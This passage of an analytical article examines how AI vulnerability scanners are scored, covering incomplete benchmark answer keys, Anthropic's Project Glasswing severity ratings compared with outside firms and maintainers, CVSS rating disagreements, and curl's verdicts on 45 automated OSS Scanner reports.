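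This rule could matter a great deal for Kolega.Dev. Each trap can match only one finding, so in a single pass at most 120 of its roughly 860 false positives were traps. At least 740 matched nothing, and the labellers had not marked any of them as harmless. Many may be false alarms or repeats, but some could be real vulnerabilities.

If one in ten of each scanner's supposed false positives were a distinct real flaw, and the labellers added these to the key, Kolega.Dev and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would tie on F1 at about 0.58. Claude's lead therefore depends on the key being nearly complete. Assuming the same rate for both scanners helps Kolega.Dev, because it reported far more unmatched findings. The share of those that are real could be lower than Claude's, and someone would have to check a random sample from each scanner to find out.

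*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* introduces the same difficulty into EVMbench by measuring the share of an agent's findings that match the answer key. This discourages over-reporting but counts a real vulnerability as an error if the key omits it.

One remedy is to build the key partly from the scanners' own findings. *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Endor Labs, which sells security tools, did this for its own benchmark. The company pooled the findings of all the tested tools and added flaws that its researchers found by hand. No tool had found any of the flaws that made up 43% of the final key. Without the manual search, a tool with a recall of 40% would have appeared to have a recall of 70%.

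### One flaw in several places

A missing permission check may affect six web addresses, and reviewers can record it as one flaw or six. If the answer key has six entries, a scanner that clearly reports the common cause in one finding may be marked as missing five. Block's format records a single vulnerability with a list of the places where it appears, and a finding that matches any of them earns full credit. But a scanner that lists one place then gets the same credit as one that lists all six, although a developer has to repair them all.

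Scanners may also label the same flaw differently, because some categories overlap in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types that security tools use. One scanner may label an SQL injection CWE-89 and another CWE-943. Block's answer key accepts every label a scanner might reasonably use, and RealVuln also accepts alternative labels.

Block matches findings using fixed rules, whereas EVMbench uses a language model. The same findings always get the same score, but the rules can overlook a correct report that points to an unexpected place. This happened when Block investigated a flaw that an outside researcher had reported in one of its web applications. Reviewers listed eight places where the flaw appeared, then ran the CodeQL analyser in three configurations. None of the findings matched, so recall was zero for all three.

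The reviewers read the unmatched findings and saw that CodeQL had found the flaw but reported it in a shared helper function that was not in the answer key. After they added that location and rescored the same results, recall rose from 0 to 1 for all three configurations.

Block lets reviewers add any real but unlisted finding to the key in this way, and turn confirmed false alarms into traps. It can then rescore every earlier scan without rerunning it. But adding discoveries from only one scanner raises that scanner's score and lowers its rivals' scores, so testers have to review every scanner's unmatched findings by the same standard. Block can restrict scoring to entries that several reviewers have approved, though one person wrote the keys for its published examples.

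### Benchmarks made by competitors

Pellew and Raza disclose that their company makes Kolega.Dev and acknowledge that this gives them the same conflict of interest they criticise in other vendors. They chose the projects, the labels, the matching rules and the main score. For example, they labelled missing authentication as a vulnerability even where a teaching project omits it on purpose. This may favour scanners that report more freely.

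They also published the labels, the scoring software and every scanner's output, so a rival can dispute an entry or rank the scanners by another score. But Kolega.Dev's workings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its developers tuned it to these 26 projects.

Johnson, who works for Endor Labs, has noticed that "the vendor who publishes the benchmark wins the benchmark" almost every time. Endor Labs won its own benchmark too, with an F1 of 0.465. She looks for published results for each project, a measure of how much the scores vary, and counts of correct findings, false alarms and misses. By that standard, she faults Endor Labs for publishing only combined results from its repeated runs.

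Using somebody else's benchmark removes only some of a vendor's control. Nethermind ran its AuditAgent on all 40 of EVMbench's repositories and reported a recall of 67%, compared with 47.5% for the best general agent in Peng and colleagues' tests. Three of those repositories were already in Nethermind's internal benchmark, so its developers may have improved the product using some of the same flaws. The 67% also does not reflect false alarms, which Nethermind's internal benchmark does count.

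## Project Glasswing: severity as rated by the model, outside firms and maintainers

EVMbench's answer key contains only flaws that auditors had already rated high severity. On live code, the first severity rating usually comes from the scanner. Anthropic has published such ratings for many findings, along with the ratings that outside firms and maintainers later gave some of the same flaws.

The ratings come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Mythos. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work in any detail. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products do not appear in Anthropic's public record.

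### From finding to patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the open-source findings from discovery to repair. The table compares its figures for May and November. These figures cover findings of every severity, including some from other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
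| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of reviewers. The firms had not reviewed 63% of the reports that maintainers received, partly because some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The 94.2% therefore does not measure the accuracy of the reports that reach maintainers.

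The dashboard lists these reports as "disclosed", which means only that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not that the flaws are public. Coopersmith (2026) explained this to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

The small number of patches in May was weak evidence that the findings were false, because most maintainers had received their reports only weeks earlier and some were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to slow down. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. The small number of patches had made some people suspicious, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

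Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint about secrecy with a public ledger. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash calculated from the finding's details, including any ratings by Claude and the outside firm. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash, so Anthropic cannot secretly change Claude's original rating after a maintainer disagrees with it. The ledger offers no such check on the roughly 30,000 findings it omits.

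### The projection of nearly 3,900

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Mythos had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings (27%) as high or critical by May. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) and rated 1,094 high or critical (62.4%). They rated the other 493 valid findings, almost a third, less severe than Mythos had.

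Anthropic then projected that the existing findings would yield "nearly 3,900" high or critical vulnerabilities:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This assumes that the 4,450 findings still awaiting review will be confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 already reviewed. Echo, whose analysis Help Net Security reported, doubts that the firms received a random sample. If Anthropic sent them its most convincing findings first, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If the rest were confirmed at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500.

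The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 findings that Mythos rated medium or low. In the November data, the firms had raised 38 of 438 such findings to high or critical. Until somebody reviews a random sample of the remaining findings, 1,094 is the safer figure to use in a comparison.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms that it is real, even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Maintainers might not fix a flaw if, for instance, an attacker could not normally reach the code or the project does not try to defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic uses the firms' verdicts because maintainers give theirs only after receiving a report.

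The true-positive rate therefore measures how often the model describes a real defect. A maintainer may want to know how often a report leads to a new security fix, and that rate could be much lower. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slow indicator of impact, though that number can include fixes for ordinary bugs.

Duplicate findings can also inflate the count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 ledger entries in November, or 23%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates as reported, which is partly why its November total was lower than October's. Most of the 37,966 findings have had no outside review, so they may include many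 more duplicates.

### VulnCheck's comparison with maintainers

The dashboard lists up to three severity ratings for a flaw. Claude rates it when first analysing it, the outside firm rates it during review, and the maintainers may rate it later, usually in a published advisory.

In September, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers'. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Garrity did not give the sample size, but if he rounded both percentages correctly, the sample contained at least 117 findings.

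Other comparisons of Claude's ratings with later ones give very different results:

| Comparison | Findings | High or critical according to Claude | High or critical according to the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May: reviewers | 1,752 | 100% | 62.4% |
| Echo, May data: maintainers and independent scorers | 27 | 85% | 63% |
| VulnCheck, September: maintainers | At least 117 | 91.5% | 51.3% |
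| Anthropic, November: outside firms | 1,868 | 76.6% | 75.5% |

How each sample was chosen explains some of the variation. In May, Anthropic counted only findings that Claude had rated high or critical, so reviewers could lower a finding out of that group but not raise one into it. Such a test would make even an unbiased scanner seem to overrate severity. Suppose maintainers consider 300 of 1,000 flaws severe. A scanner rates 240 of those as severe, along with 60 others, so its total is correct. If it reports only the 300 it rated severe, maintainers will agree with 80% of its ratings and lower the rest, but they won't see the 60 severe flaws it underrated.

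The November sample has the opposite problem because it contains only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting high- and critical-severity flaws. Findings that the firms rejected or downgraded are less likely to be included, so the near-perfect match in November is not evidence that Claude's ratings have improved since May.

It also doesn't show disagreement over whether a finding was high or critical, because it combines the two ratings. Claude rated 302 of the 1,868 findings critical, and the firms agreed on only 170. In total, Claude's rating was higher than the firm's for 169 findings and lower for 56. So Claude tended to overstate severity, even in a sample that probably favoured agreement.

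VulnCheck's sample was filtered twice. Anthropic preferred to report severe flaws, which helps explain why Claude had rated 91.5% of the sample's flaws high or critical, far above its usual 27%. The maintainers then rated only flaws they had accepted, usually in an advisory. Their figure therefore excludes reports they rejected as harmless, and including those would have widened the gap between their ratings and Claude's.

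Selecting flaws by Claude's rating could produce some of VulnCheck's 40-point gap even if Claude's ratings had no general bias. But for selection to produce the whole gap, Claude would have to be wrong, by the maintainers' standard, about nearly half the flaws it rates as severe. Either way, a maintainer who receives a report marked "high" or "critical" can't assume that the rating will prove correct.

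### VulnCheck's other criticisms

VulnCheck sells tools that help companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and Garrity's post ends with an advertisement for them. The company benefits if customers distrust the ratings that come with AI findings. However, the ledger is public, so others can repeat the comparison.

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate because the September ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This inference is weak because the number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers work. The 247 entries were also only 9% of the ledger's 2,736, so even if they had all been false alarms, the remaining 91% would match the rate Anthropic claimed at the time. A withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and replaces the entry with a new one. However,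 most of the other entries were still waiting for a fix, and maintainers may yet reject some of them.

His complaint about inconsistent figures is stronger. In November, VulnCheck found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629 patches. Poireault (2026) used the lower number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. Anyone who compares Glasswing with another scanner still has to choose between two counts that differ by a factor of almost three.

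### How ratings become inflated

A severity score depends heavily on what the rater assumes about the attacker. Version 3.1 of CVSS uses eight judgments. Four concern the difficulty of the attack: where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user must do something (UI). Three more cover the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, called scope, is whether the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. Each answer has a fixed numerical value. If the harm stays within the component, the formula is:

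Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

The next table applies this to an invented flaw that an attacker can reach over a network without difficulty or help from a user.

| What the rater believes | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can attack and do serious harm of all three kinds | 9.8 | Critical |
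| Only an administrator can attack, with the same harm | 7.2 | High |
| Only an administrator can attack, and can read only some data | 2.7 | Low |

A model that overlooks the need for administrator rights and assumes the worst possible harm will rate a low-severity defect as critical, even if it identified the defect correctly.

Claude reported that users of Temporal, a system for running business processes, could interfere with one another's work, and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because an attacker would already have to control an area holding a privileged internal credential, and could affect only work whose identity they knew. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) shows that the finding came from reading the code and that nobody had reproduced it when Anthropic sent the report. The maintainers had released a patch three weeks earlier.

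Claude rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, the outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. The attack required an existing top-level credential and gave only read access.

*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes similar reports received by its author, a developer who publishes as defnull. One warned of the damage an attacker could do after stealing the secret key that protects a website's cookies, although losing the key would already be a serious breach. Another demonstrated an error by calling an internal function directly, without the safeguards that normally surround it. Defnull recommends rating severity again after removing any condition that the software was never meant to withstand.

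These reports ignored the software's threat model, meaning its developers' understanding of what attackers can do and what the program must resist, which source code often does not state. Defnull has seen this problem most often when someone tells a model to find vulnerabilities in software without obvious flaws. That is one developer's experience, but it suggests that telling a model to find something can affect severity ratings as well as the number of false alarms.

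Anthropic's related explanation for the gap is that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it assigns a rating. Garrity suspects that the model received only a generic instruction and that an expert's prompt would produce better ratings. Both explanations could be right. Rating the same findings with and without each project's security policy would show how much the missing information matters.

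The ledger gives only severity labels such as "high", without the judgments behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude and the maintainers usually disagree about privileges, harm or something else. Claude and the maintainers may not even be using the same scale, as Garrity (2026) noted in June in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

### Human raters disagree too

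A difference between Claude's rating and a maintainer's doesn't necessarily mean Claude is wrong, because people who use CVSS at work often disagree with one another. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 of them to rate four flaws each from a set of eight. One flaw let an attacker leave malicious code on a web page for later visitors. The official guidance counts visiting the page as an action by the user, but only 58% of the raters did. The raters also split roughly 60 to 40 on whether a flaw's effects reached beyond the vulnerable component, for all five flaws that tested this.

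Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two of the flaws they had rated before, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of raters changed their answer. In the main survey, years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the CVSS documentation while rating were more accurate.

The researchers deliberately chose kinds of flaw that cause disputes, and two of the four in the follow-up involved a missing precaution, which some participants didn't consider a vulnerability. Ratings of ordinary flaws are probably more stable, so it would be unfair to compare Claude's 88% agreement with the outside firms to the participants' 57% agreement with their own earlier ratings.

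Of the 51 ratings that changed, 27 rose and 24 fell, which looks like random variation. But when Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three times out of four. Random disagreement makes individual ratings unreliable but largely cancels out in a total, while a consistent tendency to rate high also inflates the total.

A newer study, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), compared 44,180 CVEs scored by both the organisation that issued them and the US National Vulnerability Database. For 73% of the 266 issuing organisations, the two scores for the median CVE differed in at least one of the eight judgments. Interviews suggested that issuers may have private information, while the database's analysts may assume the worst when a description leaves something out. Some differences are correct, because a security feature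 that one supplier switches on by default can make the same flaw less dangerous in its product.

By a broader measure, the share of organisations with such differences fell from 48% to 16% after January 2025. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang attribute this partly to better descriptions. But the measure counts a CVE as an agreement if the database has not scored it, so the share would also fall if the database scored fewer CVEs.

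### Who is best placed to judge?

Maintainers usually know whether an attacker can reach the code, whether the project promises to resist that attack, and what else might stop it. These facts matter most for severity, and an outside reviewer has to work them out from the code and documentation. This is a good reason to prefer a maintainer's rating when a model has had little more than the source code to work from.

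However, maintainers have reasons to rate severity low. A severe rating can embarrass a project, alarm its users and force volunteers to prepare an urgent release. Maintainers may also underestimate the danger a bug poses in someone else's product if they don't know how that product uses their code.

The study of CVE scores offers a little evidence on this. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang write that, where scores differ, software vendors rate flaws about 1.2 points higher than the national database. But that figure is relative to other kinds of issuer. Once the statistical model's constant is added, vendors rate flaws slightly lower than the database, and open-source issuers rate them about 1.4 points lower. This could mean that open-source projects play down their flaws. It could equally mean that they know about defences that the database's analysts don't, especially since those analysts sometimes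 assume the worst. The model explains only 12% of the variation, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Outside firms don't have to defend the software's reputation, and they reproduce each issue before rating it, which can reveal conditions that are hard to see in a written report. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang studied a known flaw in runC, a program for running isolated applications, and asked two analysts who had built a working attack on the flaw to score it. The analysts said the attack required high privileges, while the four published ratings the study compared listed low or none. Still, Glasswing's firms work for Anthropic, and they know less about each project than its maintainers do. If they see Claude's rating before choosing their own, it may influence them.

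The maintainer's rating is the best default for comparing scanners, as long as the same maintainers rate every scanner's findings. If they rate everything low, all the scanners are affected equally. But if each scanner has searched different projects, differences in how strictly maintainers rate could decide the result. Publishing the reasons for each rating would let other people check for this.

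### What does a rise in severe CVEs measure?

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks severe CVEs reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Linux and Mozilla. In June 2026 these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high or critical CVEs as in any month before the Mythos announcement.

Ordinary variation can't easily explain such a jump, and AI almost certainly caused part of it. But the jump doesn't necessarily mean that software became 3.5 times as dangerous, because many of the flaws could have been there for years, and publishing a CVE often means that a fix is available. Epoch AI also warns that more people may have started looking for flaws, so we can't tell from a count of CVEs whether scanners improved or more people were searching.

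Epoch AI limited the list to 21 organisations to avoid unreliable reports from less reputable sources, but several of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, were Glasswing partners with early access to Mythos. CVEs may have risen less at organisations without that access. Organisations also have different policies for assigning CVEs. Mozilla grouped Mythos's 271 Firefox finds under three CVEs, so they would hardly show in the total.

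Glasswing's public open-source results are a small share of the CVEs published in 2026. VulnCheck attributed 442 to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. That count excludes flaws that partners found and reported under their own names. Anthropic says the partners found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities in the first month, but nobody outside the project has checked those ratings.

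Attacks are not necessarily a better measure of severity than ratings. In an August interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of CVEs had risen sharply but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers actually used had not grown from the year before. Only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic had been used in known attacks. A large rise in severe CVEs therefore need not bring a similar rise in attacks. But this doesn't show that the flaws were harmless, because the purpose of the search is to find and fix dangerous flaws before anyone uses them. Attackers also choose targets for reasons other than severity, such as how many people use the software and how quickly they install updates.

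## Anthropic's 45 reports to curl, November 2026

Glasswing's outside firms could not review findings as fast as Claude produced them, so Anthropic started OSS Scanner in October 2026. The service scans open-source projects that sign up and sends the results straight to their maintainers, "without human review or triage". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OSS Scanner* that this solves a problem for Anthropic. Whether it helps the maintainers depends on how much time they have. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws.

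curl joined at the end of October because Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw that curl fixed that month, according to *Daniel's week* of 14 November. On 5 November the maintainers received an automated email headed "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". That was a lot from a company whose Mythos model had found nothing more in curl in August. As Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the email rated one of the 45 medium and the other 44 low, and listed 23 more findings as ordinary bugs. Each finding came with a written report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a proposed patch.

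Within two weeks the maintainers had reached a first verdict on all 45 reports. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, including the supposed medium-severity one, which they rated low. They judged that 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and that three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

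### Three scores from one set of verdicts

These verdicts support three different scores:

Accepted as vulnerabilities: 5 / 45 = 11%

Real problems: (5 + 36) / 45 = 91%

Severity rated correctly: 4 / 45 = 9%

The last score counts only the four reports that the scanner rated low and the maintainers accepted as low. Each score could produce an accurate headline:

| What counts as correct | Score | Possible headline |
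|---|---|---|
| curl accepts a vulnerability | 11% | Maintainers reject nine in ten of Anthropic's vulnerability claims |
| curl accepts a real problem | 91% | Nine in ten of Anthropic's reports to curl describe real defects |
| curl agrees with the severity | 9% | Anthropic's scanner overrates nine in ten of its findings |

The 91% is the most useful figure for a developer who wants to fix defects of any kind, while the 11% matters more to someone deciding whether to page the security team.

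The 9% makes the scanner's ratings look worse than they were. The scanner rated 37 of the 41 real problems only one step too high, marking a bug as a low-severity vulnerability or a low-severity vulnerability as medium. Nobody at curl had to treat a trivial bug as an emergency, as a maintainer might have to with some of the Glasswing reports that Claude had marked critical. Among the five accepted vulnerabilities, the scanner rated four correctly, or 80%.

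These scores exclude the 23 findings that the scanner labelled ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not analysed by 18 November. If all 23 prove to be ordinary bugs, the scanner will have classified 28 of its 68 findings (41%) correctly. A vulnerability among them would be a rare case of a scanner understating a flaw.

### A headline written halfway through

On 9 November, VulnCheck counted 34 of the reports on curl's public issue tracker. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck wrote that this called Anthropic's true-positive rate into question.

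The curl verdicts don't really contradict that rate, which counts all real defects, not just vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner scored 91% on curl by the same measure, close to the 94.2% Anthropic had reported for findings reviewed by outside firms. The firms may not have counted every ordinary bug as valid, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. VulnCheck's numbers are better evidence against the email's subject line.

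They also show why calculating a score early is risky. On 9 November the maintainers had accepted six of the 25 reports they had judged, or 24%. By 14 November the total was five of 45, or 11%. The other 20 reports had added nothing to the total, and the maintainers had probably reversed at least one verdict, unless VulnCheck had miscounted.

### A rising bar for "low"

Stenberg warned that the maintainers were judging more strictly than before. The project had decided to gradually raise its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, and to treat more of the unlikely ones as just bugs.

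In its written policy, curl defines a low-severity vulnerability as a security problem that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger". The maintainers already had an informal category below this, called "lower than LOW". Stenberg gave an example in *a CVE dispute* (2026). curl could accept the wrong website certificate if the site's name began with a dot. But the internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attacker would mostly need access to the victim's own computer, and several other unlikely conditions would also have to hold. The maintainers fixed the bug without issuing a CVE. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes and upheld curl's decision in June 2026.

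At that time, Stenberg applied the category to "a rare few issues". In October, as the number of reports surged, he said in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that he aimed to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder" when they did not hurt any users or existing applications. Many new reports depended on sequences of options that nobody was likely to use. Others described a fault that would occur every time, so any developer who wrote a program that triggered it would notice at once.

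There are good reasons for a stricter standard. Stenberg estimates that curl's library has about thirty billion installations, and every CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their copies. The maintainers had discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but decided against it because reporters can appeal, and another organisation would then issue the CVE.

But the new standard requires the maintainers to judge how people use curl. In June Stenberg had written that the project did not know this and so could not consider it when rating severity. The maintainers were also overloaded, and each rejection saved them the work of writing an advisory. Their verdicts may still be right, but the same report could now get a different verdict than in the spring.

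### Comparing 80% with 43%

Of Anthropic's 45 reports, 80% were just bugs. Among the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in 2026, the average was about 43%. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since a 95% confidence interval for 36 out of 45 runs from about 66% to 89%. However, both the reports and the standard had changed, and two of the four figures needed to separate their effects are missing:

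| Share that were just bugs | Earlier standard | November standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from earlier in 2026 | About 43% | Unknown |
| Anthropic's 45 reports | Unknown | 80% |

The stricter standard probably explains only part of the gap. It would explain the whole gap only if the maintainers would have accepted about 17 of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities under the earlier standard. That would have brought the total to 22 accepted reports out of 45, or 49%, which seems too high given that they accepted only 21% of AISLE's reports in August.

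The comparison also makes OSS Scanner look worse than it should, because when fewer of a source's reports are false, a larger share can be bugs. Only four of Anthropic's 45 reports (9%) described no real problem. A better measure of overeagerness is the share of real problems that turned out to be vulnerabilities, which was 5 of 41 (12%) for OSS Scanner. Stenberg said only that the average acceptance rate for the year's other reports was above 11%. Since 43% of those reports were just bugs, this implies that more than 20% of the real problems in them were vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner still looks worse, but the change in standard affects this measure too.

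The other reports were not a baseline of human work either. In *"ignore the slop"*, a post from October, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. For many of these, a person had presumably judged the finding worth sending. Anthropic's service sent its findings without that step, which may explain part of the gap.

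### Older CVE counts under the new standard

The stricter standard also makes it harder to compare OSS Scanner with scanners that searched curl earlier. The one accepted flaw among Mythos's five findings in May was rated low, as were all six of AISLE's accepted flaws in August. If three of AISLE's six would now count only as bugs, its acceptance rate would fall from 21% to 10%, about the same as Anthropic's.

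Even curl's own totals have become harder to interpret. The project had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for release on 24 October, 18 on 14 November and 19 on 5 December. In the week before *Daniel's week* of 21 November, eight new reports arrived and the maintainers accepted none. Fewer flaws may have remained, or the maintainers may have become harder to persuade.

Judging old and new reports by one standard would supply the missing figures. This is possible because curl publishes every vulnerability report after handling it, including those it rejects. If around 80% of a sample of the earlier reports were also judged to be just bugs under the November standard, OSS Scanner would be no more likely than other reporters to report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. If the figure stayed near 43%, the scanner or its lack of human filtering would explain the difference. Applying the same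 standard to the CVEs credited to AISLE, Mythos and the others would show how many each would have today.

Rejudging would not remove the effect of scan order from those counts, and it would be hard to do blind because Anthropic's reports carry their own identifiers and the maintainers may remember the earlier cases. Outsiders could do some of the work, but they would not know the code as well as the maintainers do.

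### Assessing reports in public

Outsiders could follow the verdicts on Anthropic's reports because curl had changed its procedure on 26 October. Until then, people submitted vulnerability reports privately. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) explains that only the reporter and curl's security team, then seven people, could see a report while the team worked on it. Now anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity has to report it publicly on GitHub. Flaws that may be high or critical still go through the private system.

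*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl's maintainers assess each report. A maintainer first tags the report ASSESS, and anyone may comment while it has that tag. The maintainers then replace the tag with NONE, LOW or MEDIUM. NONE means the report describes no vulnerability, or one too unlikely to count. Anyone can object to a verdict, and the maintainers will reconsider if the argument is convincing. For each accepted vulnerability, they draft an advisory in public that lists the affected versions and links to the original report. They publish the CVE when they release the fix.

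Stenberg said the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. He hoped more people would help with assessments and fixes, and would spot related mistakes before a release. Attackers also get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so the policy excludes the more serious flaws. Some people worried that researchers would post a high-severity flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considered the risk low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, which would suggest that people inflate severity as much as models do.

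Under the new procedure, outsiders can check the totals and also read each of the 45 reports, try to reproduce the problem it describes and see how the maintainers classified it. Anyone who doubts the 11%, including Anthropic, can go through the 36 bugs and argue publicly that some deserve a CVE. Because verdicts can change, any score based on them needs a date.

The issue tracker does not show how Anthropic ran the scan. Stenberg did not think the company had officially said which model the service uses or how often it rescans a project. No one has published the cost.

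### High quality, but "way too eager"

Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He had already written in *"ignore the slop"* that both AI tools and human reporters were bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities. He had also noted that invented reports, a serious problem for curl in earlier years, had practically disappeared since the spring.

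The reports still took a lot of work to handle. Stenberg found them excessively long, even when the problem was simple. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often somebody had to analyse the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Most of the problems were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. Stenberg called the findings "trivial" and thought it reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if later batches were similar. Only two months earlier, however, the same service had found one of curl's worst flaws in years, so curl might miss similar flaws if it left.

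Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the verdicts. Its second batch arrived in the first week of December, with 25 findings, all rated low. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December, the maintainers postponed all work on them until after the release of curl 8.24.0 on 9 December. They will probably judge these findings by nearly the same standard as the first 45, so a comparison between the two batches should be fairer than one with reports from the spring. However, the first batch may have already included the flaws that were easiest to find.
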